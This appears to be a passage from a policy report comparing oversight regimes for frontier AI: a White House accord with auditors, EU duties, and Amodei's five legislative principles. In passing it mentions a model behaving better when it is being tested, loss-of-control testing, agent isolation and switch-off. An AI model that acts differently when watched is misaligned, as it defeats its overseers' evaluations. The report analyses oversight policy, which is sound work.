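| White House accord (September 2026) | The company, an auditor it hires and a committee of its board | The company |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | The developer, under the Commission's supervision | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but gives no prior approval |
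| Amodei's outline (November 2026) | Government agencies or third parties they license | The government, which could also block internal use and training |
| Safety case | Whoever reviews the argument | Depends on the law that requires it |

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a safety accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord creates no legal duties, and President Trump said AI companies should police themselves.

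The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards exist. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor can usefully confirm that a company's monitoring runs as described, but a company with weak standards could still pass the audit and release a dangerous model.

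Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legal force behind the checks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to AI development and proposes five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
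- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

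This outline addresses several gaps in the older rules. It covers training and internal use, where the recent incidents occurred. Embedded evaluators could see failed tests and real logs, which would help them notice a model that behaves better when it is being tested. The waiting period would leave time to study a model before it influences its successors. According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself.

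*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a cold reception for the outline outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it regulatory capture. Anthropic could well gain from rules that it already follows and that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. That is a reason to keep Anthropic from writing the tests or choosing the testers, but it doesn't make self-regulation any safer. Amodei argues that one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well.

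The outline also has the measurement problem. It would let the government block a model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public", under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions, but that procedure would need a threshold and a test that predicts the risk. Until such tests exist, a regulator could make firmer decisions about things it can check directly, such as which tools an agent may use, whether its isolation works and how quickly the company can switch it off.
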